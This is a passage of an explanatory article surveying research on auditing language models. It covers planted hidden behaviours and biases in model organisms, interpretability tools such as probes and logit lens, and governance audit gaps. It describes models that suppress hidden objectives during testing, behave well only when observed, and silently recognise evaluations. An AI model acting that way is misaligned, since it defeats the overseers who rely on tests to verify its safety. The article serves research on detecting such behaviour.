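| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

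When models answered truthfully, asking them worked best. When their answers were misleading or uninformative, two internal methods, gradients and relevance patching, added roughly 3 to 5 points. Gradients measure how much a tiny change in each part of the input would alter the answer, and relevance patching refines the same idea. The other internal methods added almost nothing.

Zhong and colleagues found a likely reason, which is that the logit lens showed what the model was reading but not what it based its decisions on. They checked what determined the importance that each method gave to a field. Whether the field was part of the rule accounted for 56 percent of the variation for relevance patching, but only about 2 percent for the logit lens, where the identity of the field accounted for 47 percent.

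The gains were largest when evidence was scarce. With three example decisions instead of ten, relevance patching added about 10 points for models that gave no explanation or a misleading one. With rules that used four fields, every method scored between 57 and 61 percent, which isn't much better than always giving the more common answer. The researchers also had an AI agent try to improve the methods, and after 78 experiments and about $600, it had raised scores by another point or two.

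### How the test models are made

These results carry over to real models only if the test models resemble them. In *How to Train Your Model Organism* (October 2026), Wang, Bau and Wallace found that some don't (a "model organism" is a model with a planted behaviour). They examined 80 of the Pando models that had no training in explanation. The training of these models covered only yes-or-no answers, so they often gave no reasons when asked for them, and the quality of their ordinary conversation fell to 86 percent of the original model's.

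Wang and colleagues retrained the 80 models on the same rules with a method that shows each model a preferred and a rejected answer instead of one correct answer. This restored much of the lost ability. The logit lens tended to improve more on models that recovered more, and the recovery accounted for about a quarter of the variation in its improvement. So part of the lens's poor performance in Pando may be due to damage to the models.

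The researchers then planted biases in medical models. Some models favoured a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, others aggressive treatment for young patients, and others low doses for Asian patients. An AI auditor examined 163 of these models and recovered the racial bias most easily and the age bias least easily. All three internal tools helped with race, but steering made the results worse for age. Without internal tools, the auditor did much better on models whose written reasoning mentioned the bias (a correlation of 0.79), which fits Pando's finding about truthful explanations. The study can't show that better-made models cause better audits, and the pattern wasn't consistent. The internal tool revealed more about a racial bias in models closer to the original, but less about a gender bias.

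An earlier experiment adds to the same worry. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless habits in models, such as bringing up submarines in any discussion of the military. They used up to seven training methods for each habit and adjusted the training so that the habit was about equally strong each time. Activation oracles identified the habit in 41 percent of attempts on these models. The figure fell to 16 percent when the researchers passed a habit on by training a second model to imitate the first one's answers, and to 11 percent when they mixed the habit into a model's normal later training, which is closer to how a real fault would arise.

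The best results in that study usually came from comparing the model with a copy made before the hidden behaviour was planted. Auditors of a commercial model seldom have such a copy, and none exists if the fault arose during the original training.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

Real faults have causes that nobody chose. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collected thousands of odd behaviours from real conversations and tested what caused them. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B got the range of a random number wrong in 26 of 30 attempts to explain a piece of code. Two values in the code had the misleading names "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared once in 30 attempts.

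They then gave another AI model the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and a tool that describes activations in prose all failed to improve its predictions. This held for two target models and for predictors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so a weak predictor alone doesn't explain the result.

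Karvonen and colleagues think planted behaviours are easier to find because they show up as something out of place, such as a secret word active in a conversation that never mentions it. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually already in the prompt. The tools detected the cause and the behaviour, but rarely the connection between them. The prose tool's output explicitly stated that connection for 0.6 percent of the edits that mattered.

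The test left out methods that alter activations because they come close to running the experiment itself. Anyone with black-box access can run that experiment for one or two dollars per behaviour, and the reporters in Rotterdam used the same method. But it works only after someone has noticed the behaviour, which they could not do if the model behaved well whenever it was observed.

### Claims that a model has no hidden objective

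Seth and Sankarapu (2026) build their argument on that last case in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. Two models could pass every test with the same answers even though one has a hidden objective that it suppresses during testing and the other doesn't. The results can't distinguish them, and more results of the same kind wouldn't either. Behavioural tests can therefore establish that a model has an ability or a bias, but not that it lacks something it would conceal.

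Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't reproduce the check, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support it. They use "audit gap" for the difference between the access a law's evidence depends on and the access outsiders actually get. They reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and company policies, and rate California's SB 53 among those with the widest gap. They think better access arrangements could close the gap for Article 55 of the EU's AI Act.

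These ratings depend on judgement, and Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 texts in the original. SB 53 also doesn't require a developer to prove that its model has no hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu accept that a company can comply with a law even when nobody can verify the underlying claim, which creates a risk that people will treat compliance as proof.

The central argument is sound, but it applies only to a model that can recognise every test. If testers could replay real users' requests and the model couldn't tell them from live ones, a model that behaved well in the test would have to behave well in use too. Such a test still wouldn't catch a trigger as rare as the contractor's in the lender example.

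AuditBench doesn't refute the argument or really test it. Its models don't disclose their behaviour when asked, but they still show it in the right circumstances, so a persistent investigator can find it. All 56 models also have a planted behaviour, and the investigator must make ten guesses each time. The success rates therefore don't show how often the investigator would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none.

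Even on generous assumptions, finding nothing is weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden behaviour, and an investigator detects 58 percent of them and never reports one that isn't there. If the investigator finds nothing, the chance that the model has one falls from 10 percent to about 4.5 percent. With a detection rate of 22 percent, the average across tools for AuditBench's hardest models, the chance falls to about 8 percent.

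### Models that recognise tests

Current models do often recognise tests. The UK's AI Security Institute asked two Claude models after an interaction whether it had been a test. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite the results:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
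| Mentioned being tested without prompting | 11.0% | 2.3% |

Someone who counted only the unprompted mentions of being tested would have concluded that the problem had almost gone away. Developers commonly report this count, and Anthropic found it significantly higher for Claude Sonnet 5 than for earlier models. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic described awareness of tests as significant "and not always verbalized". *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

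If an internal method could detect when a model silently recognises a test, auditors could discard such tests, which would answer much of Seth and Sankarapu's argument. Heidari and colleagues looked for such a method by training probes on six open-weight models to separate test prompts from ordinary requests. A probe's AUROC is the chance that it ranks a random test prompt as more test-like than a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Every model had at least one layer where the probe scored above 0.7, although at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness.

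That result may show only that the probe responded to the style of exam questions, whether or not the model treated them as a test. In most of the models, the probe was no better than a random direction at predicting which answers would mention testing. But pushing activations along the probe's direction made models mention tests more, so the direction has some connection with the behaviour.

To check such methods properly, researchers need to know whether the model took each prompt for a test. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it took the prompt for a test, and not to mention testing in its written reasoning. They then tried ten probes, 22 versions of a refined logit lens, and activation oracles, all built without knowledge of what the sign meant. None reliably predicted when the sign would appear.

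The sign seems to capture recognition of exam questions much better than recognition of safety tests. When a system prompt reminded the model of its identity, the sign appeared on 99.7 percent of general-knowledge exam questions but on only 5 percent of the prompts in HarmBench, a safety test. The study is therefore better evidence about obvious exam questions than about the realistic safety tests where silent recognition would do the most damage. The failure is still discouraging, since exam questions ought to be the easier case.

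### Internal evidence in an audit

Internal methods have had successes. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. They also cite a 2025 contest in which human teams looked for a planted objective. Three of the four teams found it, and the one that failed had no access to the training data. The contest is therefore poor evidence for interpretability in particular, because reading the data is outside-the-box access. Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5 indicates that the model is aware of crossing a line when it does something reckless for a user, which its actions alone couldn't have shown.

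None of this proves that a model has no hidden behaviour, because a probe that finds no deception may be testing for the wrong pattern. Seth and Sankarapu concede that interpretability is too immature to close the audit gap, and they propose a voluntary trial. A company would claim, for instance, that its model reliably refuses to help with biological weapons. It would support the claim with a probe, evidence of which components cause the refusals, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An independent verifier would rerun all three on protected hardware, apply minimum scores that the company couldn't lower, and publish the outcome even if the evidence didn't hold up.

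Three separate lines of evidence would be harder to game than one. But the trial covers claims that a model reliably does something, and testers can already check many of those from outside. It wouldn't test the claim that a model has no hidden objective, which is where the argument started. Seth and Sankarapu say they would revise their view if such trials showed that internal evidence is no better than well-designed tests. AuditBench and Pando already partly support that finding, though neither tried all three lines of evidence together.

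A regulator who received such evidence would also need to know whether the method behind it was sound. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper later showed that both were partly right and that their methods had made their results impossible to compare. Small choices of method can cause such conflicts. For example, when researchers swap activations to find which components matter, measuring the effect in probabilities instead of the model's raw scores can change which component ranks as most important.

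Interpretability findings have no agreed equivalent of a datasheet or model card. Lan and colleagues want the field to develop guidelines for these findings, such as running a method on a randomly scrambled network to check that it finds nothing, and reporting the cases where the method failed. They also propose a public platform for posting replications, failed attempts and corrections at any time after publication. Each claim would link to the experiments and assumptions it depends on, and everyone relying on the claim would be warned if one of these turned out to be false.

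The work on test models suggests that such a record could include which planted behaviours the method has found and missed, how researchers trained those models, whether the method needed a clean copy for comparison, and how often it raised a false alarm. Lan and colleagues want minimal guidelines that anyone can challenge, because standards could become fixed too early in such a fast-changing field or make weak studies look more rigorous than they are. They haven't yet tested the platform. It would depend on researchers checking one another's work, which currently earns them little credit.
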